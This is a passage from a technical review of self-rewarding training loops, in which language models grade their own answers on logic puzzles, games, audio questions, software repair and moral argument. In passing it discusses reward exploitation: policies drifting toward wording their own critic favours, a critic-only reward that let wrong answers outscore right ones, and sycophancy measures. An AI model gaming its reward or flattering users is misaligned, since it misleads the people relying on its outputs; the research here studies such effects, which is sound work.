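If Zoey were a knight, her statement would be true and Oliver would be a knave. But then both halves of Oliver's statement would be false, which would make his "if and only if" true, and a knave can't say anything true. So Zoey is a knave, her statement is false, and Oliver is a knight. His statement is then true, as a knight's must be.

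The puzzles came from a generator that Xie, Huang and colleagues (2024) built for *On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning*. It produces random statements for two to eight people and solves the puzzles by algorithm. Each test puzzle has exactly one solution, so a program can check any answer without error. Adding people makes the puzzles harder, because $N$ people allow $2^N$ possible answers, so researchers can train a model on easy puzzles and test it on hard ones. They can also generate puzzles that the model can't have seen.

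### Four strategies

In the basic strategy, the model writes eight solutions to each two- or three-person puzzle and then judges each solution 16 times. A solution counts as right if at least 60% of the verdicts (10 or more) accept it, and as wrong if at least 60% reject it. The loop discards the rest. Solutions labelled right and wrong form preference pairs for DPO. In the oracle run, an exact match with the answer key replaces the 16 verdicts.

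The second strategy adds up to four revisions, in which the critic explains what is wrong with a solution and the model rewrites it. When the critic rejects one version and accepts the next, the two form a pair. The third strategy repeats the basic round two or three times on the same puzzles. The fourth is a curriculum, with one round on puzzles involving two or three people and another on puzzles involving four or five.

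The table shows accuracy on 800 test puzzles with two to eight people. The last column gives the self-supervised gain as a share of the gain with true labels. It adapts "performance gap recovered" from *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), measuring both gains from the seed model.

| Gemma 3 4B, starting at 31.0% | Own verdicts | True labels | Gap | Share of gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One round | 40.7% | 46.6% | 5.9 | 62% |
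| One round with revision | 42.2% | 46.6% (no revision) | 4.4 | 72% |
| Two rounds | 43.3% | 53.2% (round 2 only) | 9.9 | 55% |
| Three rounds | 44.1% | 52.6% (round 3 only) | 8.5 | 61% |
| Curriculum | 44.8% | 53.3% (both stages) | 8.5 | 62% |

Qi and colleagues report a persistent gap of 8 to 13 points, but they compare every strategy with the 53.3% in the last row, which took two stages of training and harder puzzles. The single round trails an oracle run of the same length by 5.9 points.

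The self-supervised scores are somewhat inflated, however. Rashtchian and colleagues report results for the best threshold for labelling solutions, and their published comparisons of thresholds use test accuracy, so the test answers influenced which result was presented as the main one. One round averages 39.6% across all four thresholds, from 50% to 80%, and the curriculum averages 43.0%.

Training with the curriculum reached 44.8%, against 41.1% for training on all the puzzles at once, but part of that gap comes from the curriculum's extra round of training. Two rounds on the easy puzzles alone reached 43.3%, so the harder puzzles added little.

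The gains from the single round transferred to harder puzzles. On puzzles with six to eight people, accuracy rose from 10.3% to 17.5%, compared with 21.4% for the oracle run. The self-supervised run achieved 65% of the oracle run's gain on these puzzles, compared with 54% on the easy ones. Progress on the hardest puzzles was therefore limited under both kinds of supervision, at least in the first round.

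### Where the gains level off

Each round's gain can be compared with what true labels would have added from the same starting point.

| Gemma 3 4B | Accuracy before the round | Gain from own verdicts | Gain from true labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 31.0% | +9.7 | +15.6 |
| Round 2 | 40.7% | +2.6 | +12.5 |
| Round 3 | 43.3% | +0.8 | +9.3 |

The loop captured 62% of the available gain in the first round, 21% in the second and 9% in the third. Averaged over the four thresholds, the model ended the third round slightly below the 43.3% it started from.

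The gains shrank because of the model's own labels. True labels from the oracle still produced large gains on the same puzzles, so it is unlikely that the model had learned all it could from them or that reusing them had stopped working. A before-and-after comparison would have shown only that the gains shrank, leaving all three explanations open.

Another set of runs supports the same conclusion. Qi and colleagues first trained the model with true labels, reaching 46.6%, and then trained it on its own labels for puzzles with four or five people. Accuracy averaged 46.7% across the four thresholds, so the self-supervised stage added almost nothing. Using true labels in that stage added 6.7 points. If improving the policy also improved the critic enough, this stronger model should have been able to keep improving on its own labels.

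Self-supervision was still a good first step. A self-supervised stage followed by an oracle stage finished at 53.3%, the same as two oracle stages.

### How well the model checks its own answers

Qi and colleagues tested the critic on 50 right and 50 wrong solutions to training puzzles, before and after one round.

| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
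| Gemma 3 4B, before | 26 of 50 | 21 of 50 | 0.10 |
| Gemma 3 4B, after | 31 of 50 | 9 of 50 | 0.44 |
| Gemma 3 1B, before | 16 of 50 | 15 of 50 | 0.02 |
| Gemma 3 1B, after | 18 of 50 | 11 of 50 | 0.14 |

The 4B critic's discrimination rose considerably. The rise is probably real, but its size is very uncertain, with a 95% interval of about 0.08 to 0.60 if the samples are treated as independent. The 1B critic's change is within the noise. Qi and colleagues emphasize the critic's failure to accept right answers, because without accepted answers the loop has no preferred answers to train on. In the 4B model, though, the larger change was the fall in wrong answers accepted.

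The policy's progress is puzzling given these rates. When the critic gives different verdicts to a right and a wrong solution, it favours the right one about 60% of the time at the original error rates and about 88% of the time after one round. Discarding close votes should improve both figures. Yet the policy gained 9.7 points with the poor critic and 2.6 with the much better one, when true labels could have added 12.5.

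The 88% may not hold for solutions the new policy writes. After a round of training towards answers the critic accepts, the remaining mistakes could be ones the critic tends to miss, as in the GSM8K audit. The checkpoint grid would test this directly. Qi and colleagues also did not break down the critic's accuracy by the number of people in the puzzle, so we don't know whether it can judge the harder puzzles.

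*Do self-rewarding language models bootstrap?* compares critic accuracy across subjects, model sizes and prompts on samples of 60 questions, using Gemini 2.5 Pro with the true answers to decide which verdicts were right. Depending on the prompt, the 4B critic was right 53 to 60% of the time on the puzzles and 81 to 89% on MATH problems. A 27B critic was right 68 to 90% of the time on the puzzles and 90 to 94% on MATH. The MATH figures are less impressive than they look, because Gemma 3 4B solves about three-quarters of such problems, and a critic that accepted all its answers would be right about that often.

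For both model sizes, the prompt written specially for the puzzles did worst. The 27B critic's accuracy was 68% with that prompt and 90% with a generic one. Some of the gap to true labels may therefore come from the wording of the critic's instructions rather than a limit on what the model can check.

### The near-match at 12B

| One round of training | Start | Own verdicts | With revision | True labels | Best share of gain |
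|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 7.8% | 8.4% | 7.8% | 12.5% | 13% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 31.0% | 40.7% | 42.2% | 46.6% | 72% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 17.3% | 19.4% | 19.4% | 30.6% | 16% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 47.5% | 51.1% | 52.8% | 53.6% | 87% |

With revision, Gemma 3 12B scored within a point of the oracle run. Qi and colleagues describe this as 98.5% of oracle performance, but the untrained model was already at 89%. The revision run achieved 87% of the oracle run's gain over the untrained model, the highest share in the study.

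The two runs differ in the solutions they label as well as in the source of the labels. The self-generated run includes revised solutions, and revision can find a right answer to a puzzle that the model failed in all eight direct attempts. The oracle run labelled only direct attempts, so a matched comparison would apply true labels to the revised solutions as well. Oracle labels also had less room to improve the model at this size, because the 12B model already solved 78% of the kind of puzzles used in training.

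Revision helps only if it corrects more answers than it spoils. In a sample of 100 solutions from the 4B model, one revision corrected 27 wrong answers and made 12 right ones wrong. For the 1B model the two numbers were close, especially on harder puzzles. That model may have had no puzzle-solving ability to improve on, since it solved 7.8% of the test puzzles and random guessing would solve about 7%.

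Qi and colleagues suggest that the need for true answers may shrink as models become more capable. Size alone can't be enough, because Qwen2.5 7B recovered much less of the oracle's gain than the smaller Gemma 3 4B. In *The Self-Verification Cliff*, Jain tested newer models on 86 competition mathematics problems and also found a large gap between producing a right answer and picking one. GPT-5.4-mini reached the right answer in at least one of eight attempts on 54.7% of problems, but picked a right answer on only 41.9%. Jain reports a wider gap for the stronger of the two models tested. Two models are too few to establish a trend, but the result is a reason not to extrapolate from the 12B run to more capable models.

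### What the oracle run leaves open

The share of the oracle's gain that a model recovers does not measure how much its critic's judgement contributed. Shao and colleagues found that some Qwen models improve even with random rewards. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of noisy rewards, reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 21.4 points on MATH-500 with random rewards and 29.1 with true rewards. Random rewards thus recovered 74% of the gain, a larger share than Gemma recovered in most runs on its own verdicts, though the gain from random rewards largely vanished on a newer test, AIME 2025.

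The effect also appears outside the Qwen family. In *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), coin-toss rewards raised a checkpoint of OLMo 2, an open model, from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. The training prompts in that run contained random tokens and an instruction to solve a mathematics problem. Both results come from reinforcement learning. Random labels may do less in DPO, since random grades produced no gain in Stranges and Yang's DPO experiment. A third run with shuffled labels would show how much of Gemma's first-round gain depended on a critic.

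Oracle supervision can raise accuracy well above the 30.6% that the oracle run reached in Qi and colleagues' study. *Logic-RL* (Xie, Gao and colleagues, 2025) used reinforcement learning with an answer checker to raise a closely related model, a 7B Qwen2.5, from 19% to 89% on puzzles with two to eight people. That model trained for 3,600 steps on puzzles with three to seven people, whereas the model in Qi and colleagues' study trained for one round on the easiest puzzles.

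An oracle can label only what the policy writes. If the policy solves a puzzle 1% of the time, eight attempts include a right solution about 8% of the time, and otherwise the puzzle yields no pair of right and wrong solutions to train on. Chauhan, Rajput and Kosaraju (2026), in *When Can Self-Play Fix a False Belief?*, demonstrated this problem by teaching Qwen3-4B-Base to misread two phrases and then running the same self-training loop with different answer keys. The model learned to read "at most n" as excluding n, and it didn't recover when the key came from its own code, which repeated the error. When the key came from a copy without the misreading, correct answers rose from at most 5% to between 23% and 58% in three rounds. The model also learned to count the "k-th smallest" item from zero. This misreading barely changed in one six-round run with the better key, because the model almost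 never produced an answer that the key could reward.

A model trained on its own critic's labels could also do worse than one trained on true labels and still be bootstrapping, because the critic could improve every round and produce further gains while making more mistakes than an answer key. If the critic was good from the start and never changed, the model could match the oracle-trained one without any bootstrapping. Only a run with a frozen critic can separate these cases.

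### Smaller gains on ordinary benchmarks

Qi and colleagues also ran the basic strategy on 20,000 examples from OpenThoughts3, a reasoning dataset that includes proofs and science questions. Gemma 3 4B gained 1.6 points on MATH-500 and 2.9 on TabMWP, which tests word problems with tables, and lost 0.2 on GSM8K. Qwen2.5 7B gained 2.5 points on MATH-500 and less than half a point on GSM8K and TabMWP. Increasing Gemma's training set from 20,000 to 40,000 pairs brought little further improvement, and its scores on TabMWP and the logic puzzles fell slightly.

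Qi and colleagues attribute the smaller gains to open-ended problems, on which a critic can't reliably tell a plausible solution from a correct one. But they did no oracle run, because many of these problems have no checkable answer. True labels might have added just as little to models that already had extensive training in mathematics.

### The five tests on the puzzles

Gemma 3 4B and 12B pass the first test, improvement on an outside measure, although Qi and colleagues used the answer key to help choose the threshold. The 4B model also passes the second test because its critic improved after one round, although the sample was small. This is one of the clearer cases of a critic improving without training on gradings. The third test remains open because Qi and colleagues did not run a comparison with the first critic frozen. On the fifth test, the gains nearly stopped by the third round,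 even though true labels could still have improved the models a lot.

The fourth test is whether the loop beats the seed model choosing among its own samples. Qi and colleagues did not run this comparison, but they measured how often at least one of 32 attempts was right. For the 4B model, this rate rose only from 78.0% to 78.8% over three rounds, while single-answer accuracy rose by 13 points. They interpret this as sharpening. The measure is weak on these puzzles because 32 random guesses would include the right answer about 60% of the time. On MATH-500, where guessing helps much less, the rate also barely changed over three rounds, from 93.8% to 94.0%, but single-answer accuracy rose by only 2.5 points.

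## Self-judging in software, games, audio and moral argument

A program can check every answer to a logic puzzle, but few tasks outside mathematics allow that. Four studies from 2026 let models judge their own work in text-based games, questions about sound recordings, software repair and moral argument. The outside check on these judgments gets weaker in that order. A game engine computes the true reward for every move, while an answer key for audio questions covers only the final answer. For failed software repairs, the outside check was another model's judgment, and moral dilemmas have no answer key.

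### Games with a hidden score

*S³Gym* (Shi, Tao and colleagues, 2026) had seven language models play seven text-based games. With every move, the model also predicted the reward that move would earn. The game engine recorded the true reward but did not show it to the model. These self-scores are forecasts, whereas the critics in earlier sections graded finished answers.

Each run had 30 practice episodes. The model's weights stayed fixed, so the model learned only from text in its prompt. This text was either a record of earlier moves and self-scores or the model's own summary of them. After every three practice episodes, the model played three test episodes under harder conditions. In Minesweeper, for example, it had two extra lives in practice but none in the tests.

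The table covers 98 runs and 116,117 moves. Agreement is the share of moves on which the model and the engine agreed about whether there was a positive reward.

| Game | Agreement | Predicted a reward, got none | Predicted none, got a reward | Highest possible discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 49.6% | 36.5% | 13.9% | 0.05 |
| Trust Evolution | 66.5% | 29.1% | 4.4% | 0.44 |
| Minesweeper | 82.0% | 6.2% | 11.8% | 0.65 |
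| Nullify | 82.7% | 17.0% | 0.4% | 0.77 |
| Tetris | 84.6% | 15.1% | 0.2% | 0.81 |
| Snake | 87.9% | 11.0% | 1.1% | 0.81 |
| Plants vs. Zombies | 88.1% | 3.2% | 8.7% | 0.78 |

Shi and colleagues point out that a judge can easily reach high agreement when most moves earn no reward. If fewer than 12% of moves in Snake earned a reward, a judge that always predicted zero would have had higher agreement than the models.

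Discrimination would be more informative, but calculating it requires the share of moves that earned a reward, which the published reliability figures leave out. They do set an upper limit. Let $p$ be that share, $o$ the share of moves with a falsely predicted reward and $u$ the share with a missed one. Then

$$\text{discrimination} = 1 - \frac{u}{p} - \frac{o}{1-p} \;\le\; 1 - \left(\sqrt{u} + \sqrt{o}\right)^2$$

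whatever the value of $p$. The last column of the table gives this limit. In Chess, where the model has to predict the positions of many pieces on a large board, the self-scores could hardly separate rewarded moves from unrewarded ones. In the other games, discrimination could be anywhere up to the limit.

Shi and colleagues then tested whether accurate judging led to improvement. They cut each run into blocks of three practice episodes, from one test to the next. For each block, they calculated the model's agreement with the engine and the change in its test score,

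$$g_t = \frac{y_t - y_{t-3}}{y_{\max} - y_{\min}}$$

where $y_t$ is the average test score after $t$ practice episodes, and the denominator is the range of scores in that game. Across all games, the correlation between agreement and $g_t$ was −0.010. They repeated the calculation with a measure of how close the self-scores came to the size of the true rewards, and the correlation was −0.018.

Ten blocks in each of 98 runs make at most 980 data points, so the standard error is about 0.03 if the blocks are independent. The data therefore rule out a correlation much above 0.05 between the measured quantities, but judging and learning could still be linked, because a score from three test episodes is very noisy.

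Test scores in Nullify are noisy. The game's published averages are consistent with each episode scoring 0 or 1. If a model's true success rate stays at 40%, the difference between two consecutive test scores still has a standard deviation of 40 percentage points. If the true rate instead changes between tests, typically by 5 points, even a perfect predictor of that change would have a correlation of only 0.12 with the measured change. If judging accuracy had a correlation of 0.3 with true improvement, the measured correlation would then be about 0.04, which is too small to distinguish from zero with these data.

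The measures of judging have problems too. Agreement can rise as play gets worse, because fewer moves earn anything. The second measure, average error, rescales self-scores and true rewards separately, using the lowest and highest value of each, so one extreme self-score can distort all the others. This may be why the average error in Plants vs. Zombies was 0.88 on a scale from 0 to 1, even though the models were usually right about whether a move would earn anything.

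The models could also learn from information other than their self-scores. A player can see that it has hit a mine whatever reward it predicted, so it can still learn when its self-scores are inaccurate. Accurate self-scoring doesn't guarantee learning either. GPT-5.5's summary of its Plants vs. Zombies games contained sensible advice about early defence and covering threatened lanes, but the model's test score fell from 38.67 to 32.33. Shi and colleagues consider the advice too coarse for a game that depends on timing and the exact state of the board. Their conclusion that accurate self-scoring is not enough for improvement is plausible, but the correlations are weak evidence for it.

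A separate experiment was closer to a self-rewarding loop because it changed the model's weights. Shi and colleagues repeatedly fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on its own moves, keeping those with high self-scores and dropping or correcting those with low ones. Its score in Trust Evolution rose from 0 to as high as 30, with an average of 8.7 after training began. Its score in Plants vs. Zombies fell from 23 to 6 after the first update and stayed there. Scores in three other games remained at zero, and the remaining two games showed small or temporary gains. The analysis of judging accuracy does not include these runs, so it is unknown whether inaccurate self-scores caused the fall in Plants vs. Zombies.

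### Audio questions with an answer key

In *AudioRSI* (Fan, Ren and colleagues, 2026), the critic's verdicts change the weights directly, but the answer key also contributes to the reward. Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, a model that accepts sound as well as text, answers multiple-choice questions about recordings. It writes eight solutions to each question, and a recent copy of the same model compares the reasoning in each solution with that in the other seven. A win counts as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a loss as 0. The average, $c$, goes into the reward:

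$$R = \mathbb{1}[\text{answer correct}] + \mathbb{1}[\text{format valid}] + c$$

Each $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 if its condition holds and 0 otherwise. The critic receives the audio as input, so it can reject reasoning that refers to a sound that isn't in the recording. Every 200 training steps, the current policy replaces the critic if the policy is at least as accurate on a batch of labelled questions.

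The loop still depends on an outside answer key, which supplies part of the reward and determines whether a new critic may replace the old one. The key also limits the harm a bad critic can do to the policy. If both solutions follow the format, a wrong answer that wins all seven comparisons gets the same reward as a right answer that loses all seven, so the critic can never make a wrong answer score higher than a right one. In the GSM8K audit, the critic's approval was the whole reward, so nothing prevented wrong answers from scoring higher.

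Fan and colleagues tested the model on MMAU test-mini, a set of 1,000 questions about speech, music and other sounds. Accuracy was 65.2% before training. The comparison run with an outside judge used a frozen copy of Ke-Omni-R as the critic. Ke-Omni-R was trained from the same starting point, with rewards only for correct answers and valid format.

| Source of the critic's verdicts | Accuracy after training |
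|---|---|
| No critic, answer and format rewards only | 74.6% |
| Frozen outside judge | 75.1% |
| Own critic, replaced every 50 steps | 74.6% |
| Own critic, replaced every 100 steps | 75.6% |
| Own critic, replaced every 200 steps | 76.1% |
| Own critic, replaced every 500 steps | 76.0% |
| Own critic, replaced every 1,000 steps | 75.1% |

Training without a critic produced most of the improvement, adding 9.4 points. The best self-critique run added 1.5 more, or 15 questions out of 1,000, and beat the frozen judge by 10 questions. Fan and colleagues trained each version once, so differences this small could come from chance in training. They also used this benchmark to compare replacement intervals, and the highest of five noisy results tends to be an overestimate.

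The results over the course of training are a little more persuasive. The run with the updated critic led the frozen-judge run at every checkpoint in the second half. The gap nearly closed around step 5,000, after which the frozen-judge run levelled off and the updated-critic run rose again. But successive checkpoints of one run are not independent, so leading at many of them is weaker evidence than winning in many separate runs.

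The comparison also changes two things at once, because the frozen judge is a different model as well as static. Fan and colleagues did not test a critic frozen at the policy's own starting weights. Their closest setting replaced the critic every 1,000 steps and finished a point below the best interval. Replacing it every 50 steps did even worse, so more frequent updates did not consistently help. Frozen votes did about as well as updated ones in mathematics, and the audio results are too close together to show otherwise.

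The evidence that the critic is a useful supplement to the answer key is stronger. The self-critique run also beat the run without a critic by 0.4, 1.4 and 3.1 points on three other benchmarks, which were not used to choose the interval. These results are not evidence that updating the critic helps.

The evidence on the critic's accuracy is very thin. Three people judged four pairs of solutions without knowing the critic's verdicts, and all three agreed with the critic on every pair. Even if the four pairs were a random sample, a critic that agreed with people only 40% of the time would match them on all four about once in 40 tries. Fan and colleagues describe the check as illustrative, and they did not measure whether agreement changed during training.

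The answer key could have supplied a much larger test of the critic, using pairs with one right and one wrong answer. But the reward already favours the right answer in those pairs. The critic matters most when two solutions are both right or both wrong, and the key can't show which of them has the better reasoning. High agreement with the key would be some evidence that the critic is generally competent, but it wouldn't directly test how well the critic judges reasoning in those cases.

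GPT-4o Audio, an outside model, compared the reasoning and preferred the trained model's solutions to those of the run without a critic 74.7% of the time. Fan and colleagues caution that this judge is weaker on MMAU than the models it was comparing and may favour explicit wording. The trained model's solutions were much more explicit, with 22.2% containing phrases that justify the choice of answer, compared with 3.5% without a critic. Either better reasoning or a more persuasive style could explain the judge's preference.

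### Failed software repairs

In *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), models repair bugs in real software projects by searching the code, editing files and running commands. The project's tests decide whether a repair succeeds. The paper's method, Behavioral Self-Rewarding, uses the model's own judgement only to rank attempts with the same test result, and in the main experiments the model ranks only failed attempts.

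The method addresses a common problem in this kind of training. The model makes eight attempts at each task, and if all eight fail, they all get the same reward and the model learns nothing from them, as happens when votes are unanimous in mathematics. Yet one attempt may have found the faulty function, while another may have worked only in the wrong file.

To rank the failures, the current model reads summaries of two attempts at a time. The summaries keep the commands and their results but leave out the model's private reasoning. The model then judges which attempt made more progress and whether the difference is slight, clear or strong. A statistical model of the same form as the one behind the Elo scores in Meta-Rewarding turns these judgments into a score for each attempt. Wu and colleagues standardize the scores, set those near the average to zero and scale the rest so that the largest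 bonus or penalty is about 0.15.

Suppose four attempts pass and four fail, and the failures have standardized scores of 1.2, 0.3, −0.3 and −1.2. The middle two are within half a standard deviation of the average, so their reward stays at 0. The best failure receives about +0.15 and the worst about −0.15, while every passing attempt receives 1. The critic can't raise a failing attempt's reward above a passing one's, however badly it ranks the failures.

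Wu and colleagues include the correct repair in the critic's prompt, but not in the policy's, so that the critic can tell which files and edits were relevant. This reference makes judging much easier, and it is outside supervision. Their ablations do not include a critic without the reference, so they can't separate the model's own judgement from its ability to compare an attempt with a known solution.

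The table shows the share of bugs each trained model repaired, averaged over three evaluations. SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks and SWE-bench-Live Lite has 300.

| Model and training steps | Verified, tests only | Verified, with self-ranking | Live Lite, tests only | Live Lite, with self-ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, 270 steps | 31.0% | 33.2% | 7.1% | 8.7% |
| Qwen3-14B, 400 steps | 32.1% | 34.7% | 6.3% | 8.1% |
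| Qwen3-32B, 270 steps | 34.4% | 35.5% | 7.7% | 8.6% |

Self-ranking scored higher in every comparison. On SWE-bench Verified, the 14B model's gains are 2.5 to 3 times the standard error implied by the repeated evaluations, while the 32B model's gain is about as large as its standard error. These standard errors don't include variation between training runs.

Wu and colleagues also ran a control that most of the mathematics experiments lacked, giving failed attempts random rewards of the same size. The 14B model then repaired 30.9% of the bugs, compared with 31.0% for tests alone, so the ranking seems to carry useful information. Ranking only the successful attempts gave 32.0%, and ranking both groups gave 33.1%, no better than ranking only the failures. Self-ranking added about 20% to training time, but extra time doesn't explain the gain, because the 14B model did better after 270 steps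 with self-ranking than after 400 steps without it.

To check the critic during training, Wu and colleagues sampled 200 of its comparisons every 10 steps and had Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 model judge them again. They report agreement as macro F1, which combines precision and recall for each possible verdict and averages the results. With two verdicts that are about equally common, macro F1 is close to the share of matching verdicts, and random guessing scores about 0.5. The critic generally scored between 0.6 and 0.7, so its verdicts matched Kimi's in roughly 120 to 140 of the 200 comparisons. Agreement was somewhat lower at later checkpoints.

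At a single checkpoint, the 95% interval is about ±0.07, so two readings of 0.60 and 0.70 may not reflect a real difference. A decline sustained over many checkpoints would be much harder to attribute to chance, but Wu and colleagues do not report a slope. They drew fresh comparisons from the current policy each time, so each critic was tested only on attempts from its own checkpoint, the diagonal of the checkpoint grid. The trend therefore can't separate a worse critic from attempts that are harder to rank.

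The level of agreement is also hard to interpret because Kimi makes errors, some of which the critic may share. For a stronger oracle, researchers could restart the agent several times from the end of each failed attempt and count how often it then repairs the bug. This would take a lot of compute, but it would measure progress directly instead of relying on another model's judgment.

The policy kept improving while agreement declined. This is not very surprising, since the tests supplied most of the reward and a model trained on tests alone also improves. The study supports using self-judging to supplement tests, but the critic showed no sign of the improvement that bootstrapping requires.

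### Moral argument

In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) trained Gemma 4 4B to argue well about moral dilemmas, hoping that it would also judge them well. The reward had no outside check, because the model itself supplied all the judgements of argument quality that it was trained on.

The dilemmas came from four novels, including *Les Misérables* and *Crime and Punishment*. A larger Gemma model found conflicts between two duties and translated each conflict into logical statements. A logic solver then checked that a person could fulfil either duty but not both, which left 156 of 185 candidates. This check confirms that the encoded duties conflict, but it can't determine which duty should prevail.

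The model argued each dilemma from five ethical perspectives, such as utilitarianism and Kantian ethics, and wrote eight arguments for each. It then compared all 28 pairs in both orders. If its preference changed with the order, the loop counted a tie. The loop used these results to calculate a strength for each argument, then subtracted a penalty for being longer than the other seven. The critic used the policy's current weights at every step.

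De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues used several partial substitutes for an oracle. They compared the critic's preferences with human ratings of argument quality and tested the policy's moral judgements on outside benchmarks, some of which measure only consistency.

The human ratings came from IBM-ArgQ-30k, a collection of short arguments on debate topics. The critic judged 15,000 pairs of arguments in both orders. Before training, it preferred the same argument in both orders for 66.5% of the pairs, and it agreed with people on 78.5% of those. Agreement was 93.3% where the human preference was strongest and 55.0% where people were nearly undecided.

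After training, agreement appeared unchanged. On the 6,433 pairs where both the old and new critics had a consistent preference, it went from 82.4% to 82.2%, with a 95% interval of −0.5 to +0.1 points for the change. This is one of the few results in the field precise enough to call flat. But the share of pairs without a consistent preference rose from 33.5% to 47.3%.

Leaving out unresolved pairs hides this loss. If each one counts as half correct, as ties did earlier, the original critic's pairwise accuracy was about 69%. The trained critic's would be about 67% if it did as well on the other pairs it resolved as on the shared ones, and about 64% if it did no better than chance on them. The trained critic was as accurate as before when it reached a verdict, but it reached one less often, so it probably separated good arguments from bad ones less well overall.

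The policy changed much more. It used words such as "must" and "should" far more often, and "because" less often. The reward favoured these words of obligation more than any other feature of style that De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues measured. Answers also grew from 780 to 1,078 words. The length penalty could not stop this, because it compares an argument only with others written at the same time and has no effect if they all get longer together.

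The trained policy was more decisive on the outside benchmarks, but its moral judgement did not improve.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict changes when the options swap places | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| Advice is indirect | 25.5% | 6.2% |
| Sides with whoever tells the story | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Accepts the user's framing of the problem | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| Picks the correct moral of a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% |

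The first row covers ambiguous moral scenarios. A lower figure means that the policy's verdict depends less on the order of the options, which is desirable but doesn't make the verdict right. The third row shows how often the model agrees with both narrators when a dispute is presented from each side in turn. This measure of sycophancy hardly changed. The fables are the only test with one accepted answer, and accuracy there fell by 3.1 points (95% interval 1.5 to 4.8).

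The evaluated models themselves scored indirectness and acceptance of the user's framing, so those two rows are less reliable. Scores from a frozen Gemma 4 model with 31 billion parameters confirmed the direction of both changes, but the levels were very different. By those scores, the original model accepted the user's framing in 54.3% of its replies, not 5.2%.

The gain in consistency did not require training. When De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues put four selected examples in the original model's prompt, its verdicts changed with the order of the options in 2.1% of cases. Four random examples reduced the figure to 4.3%. The original model could already give stable verdicts, so the gain from training looks like sharpening. The selected examples also reduced sycophancy to 26.8%, but the model then accepted the user's framing in 29.0% of cases.

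The trained model gave more consistent moral verdicts but became less consistent at judging other people's arguments. Its preference changed with the order of presentation in 38.5% of pairs, up from 29.9%. A model can therefore score better as a policy without becoming a better critic, even when both roles involve choosing between two options.

Agreement with people also has a narrower meaning here than in mathematics. The human raters assessed whether arguments were good, not whether their conclusions were morally right, and a strong argument can defend a bad conclusion. They also rated short arguments written by people, whereas the critic had to compare the policy's own long arguments, which no human judged. Even perfect agreement with the raters would not show that rewarding good arguments leads to good moral judgement, and the benchmark results suggest that in this experiment it did not.

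The study covers one model size, with one run of each version. Two variants also became more consistent without judging better. One used synthetic dilemmas, and the other also trained the model's private reasoning. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues did not train against a fixed judge, so they can't say whether the change in style came from self-judging or would follow from any reward for argument quality.

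## What theory says a closed loop can gain

A loop that trains only on its own answers and grades receives no new facts about the world, so it seems that it should gain nothing. Information theory makes this objection precise. Let $W$ stand for whatever the model is supposed to know, $\theta_0$ for the seed model's weights and $\theta_1$ for its weights after a self-graded round. The answers and grades come from $\theta_0$ alone, with no second look at $W$. The data-processing inequality then gives

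$$I(W; \theta_1) \le I(W; \theta_0)$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the amount by which knowing the weights reduces uncertainty about $W$. The same holds for every later round.

If no training text recorded who won a village chess tournament, no number of training rounds will supply the name, though they may make the model more confident in a guess. The inequality holds only if no outside information enters the loop. New prompts can add such information, and so can the choice of a checkpoint, which Yuan and colleagues made with help from Claude 2.

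But mutual information doesn't measure how much computation it takes to reach an answer. The factors of 8,051 follow from the rules of arithmetic, so a model that has learned those rules already has all the information it needs to find the factors. It may still fail to find them, even though checking that 83 × 97 = 8,051 takes only one multiplication. The inequality therefore strictly limits which facts a model can gain from a closed loop, but puts almost no limit on how much its mathematical skill can improve.

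Huang and colleagues build their reply on this difference, describing self-improvement as computational rather than statistical. The model contains "hidden knowledge" that is hard to extract, and the loop uses extra computation to extract it by sampling and checking answers. Training then stores the result, so the model can later answer without the search. Finding a language model's most likely answer is NP-hard in the worst case, which means that no efficient general method is known, but computing the probability of a given answer is easy.

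This reply shows that a loop can gain something, but not that any particular model's checks are right. Neither side of the argument settles whether the checks improve over time.

Training can teach a model to immediately give the answer it would have picked from many parallel samples. But Huang and colleagues cite work showing that training can't, in general, replace a long series of steps that each depend on the last. This may be why the policy in the GSM8K audit, which could write only a short trace, learned almost nothing from verdicts that were nearly all correct.

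### The generation–verification gap

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, turned the difference between producing and recognizing good answers into a quantity that researchers can measure. In their framework, a model generates answers, verifies them, filters or reweights them by its own verdicts, and trains on what remains. If $J(f)$ is the average true quality of model $f$'s answers, and $J(f_v)$ the average after the filtering, the generation–verification gap is

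$$\text{gap} = J(f_v) - J(f)$$

An oracle measures both terms of the gap, which is what one round would add if training reproduced the filtered answers perfectly. A real gain therefore needs a model that sometimes does better than its average, verdicts that help pick out those better answers, and training that copies them faithfully.

For a critic that accepts or rejects, the gap follows from its error rates. With $a$ for the policy's accuracy on a question and $y$ for the share of answers the critic accepts,

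$$\text{gap} = \frac{a\,(1-a)\,(\text{TPR} - \text{FPR})}{y}$$

The critic from the earlier examples accepts 90% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones. When the policy is right 30% of the time, 49% of the accepted answers are right, a gap of 19 points. When the policy is right 90% of the time, 95% of the accepted answers are right, a gap of 5 points. Song and colleagues therefore also use a relative gap, which divides the gap by the share of answers the policy gets wrong. The relative gap is 27% in the first case and 53% in the second.

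The formula applies to each question separately. A model that is always right on 30% of the questions and always wrong on the rest has the same average accuracy, but no filter can improve it.

The gain over several rounds depends on why the critic errs. If each verdict errs independently, every round multiplies the odds of a right answer by 0.90/0.40, or 2.25, and accuracy rises from 30% to 49%, 68%, 83% and 92% over four rounds. A mediocre critic that never improves would eventually bring the policy's accuracy close to 100%.

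Now suppose the critic's errors are fixed, so that it always accepts the same 40% of wrong answers. The first round removes every answer the critic rejects. The critic then accepts all the remaining answers, right or wrong, so further rounds leave accuracy at 49%. Its discrimination on the policy's answers has dropped from 0.50 to zero, even though the critic itself hasn't changed.

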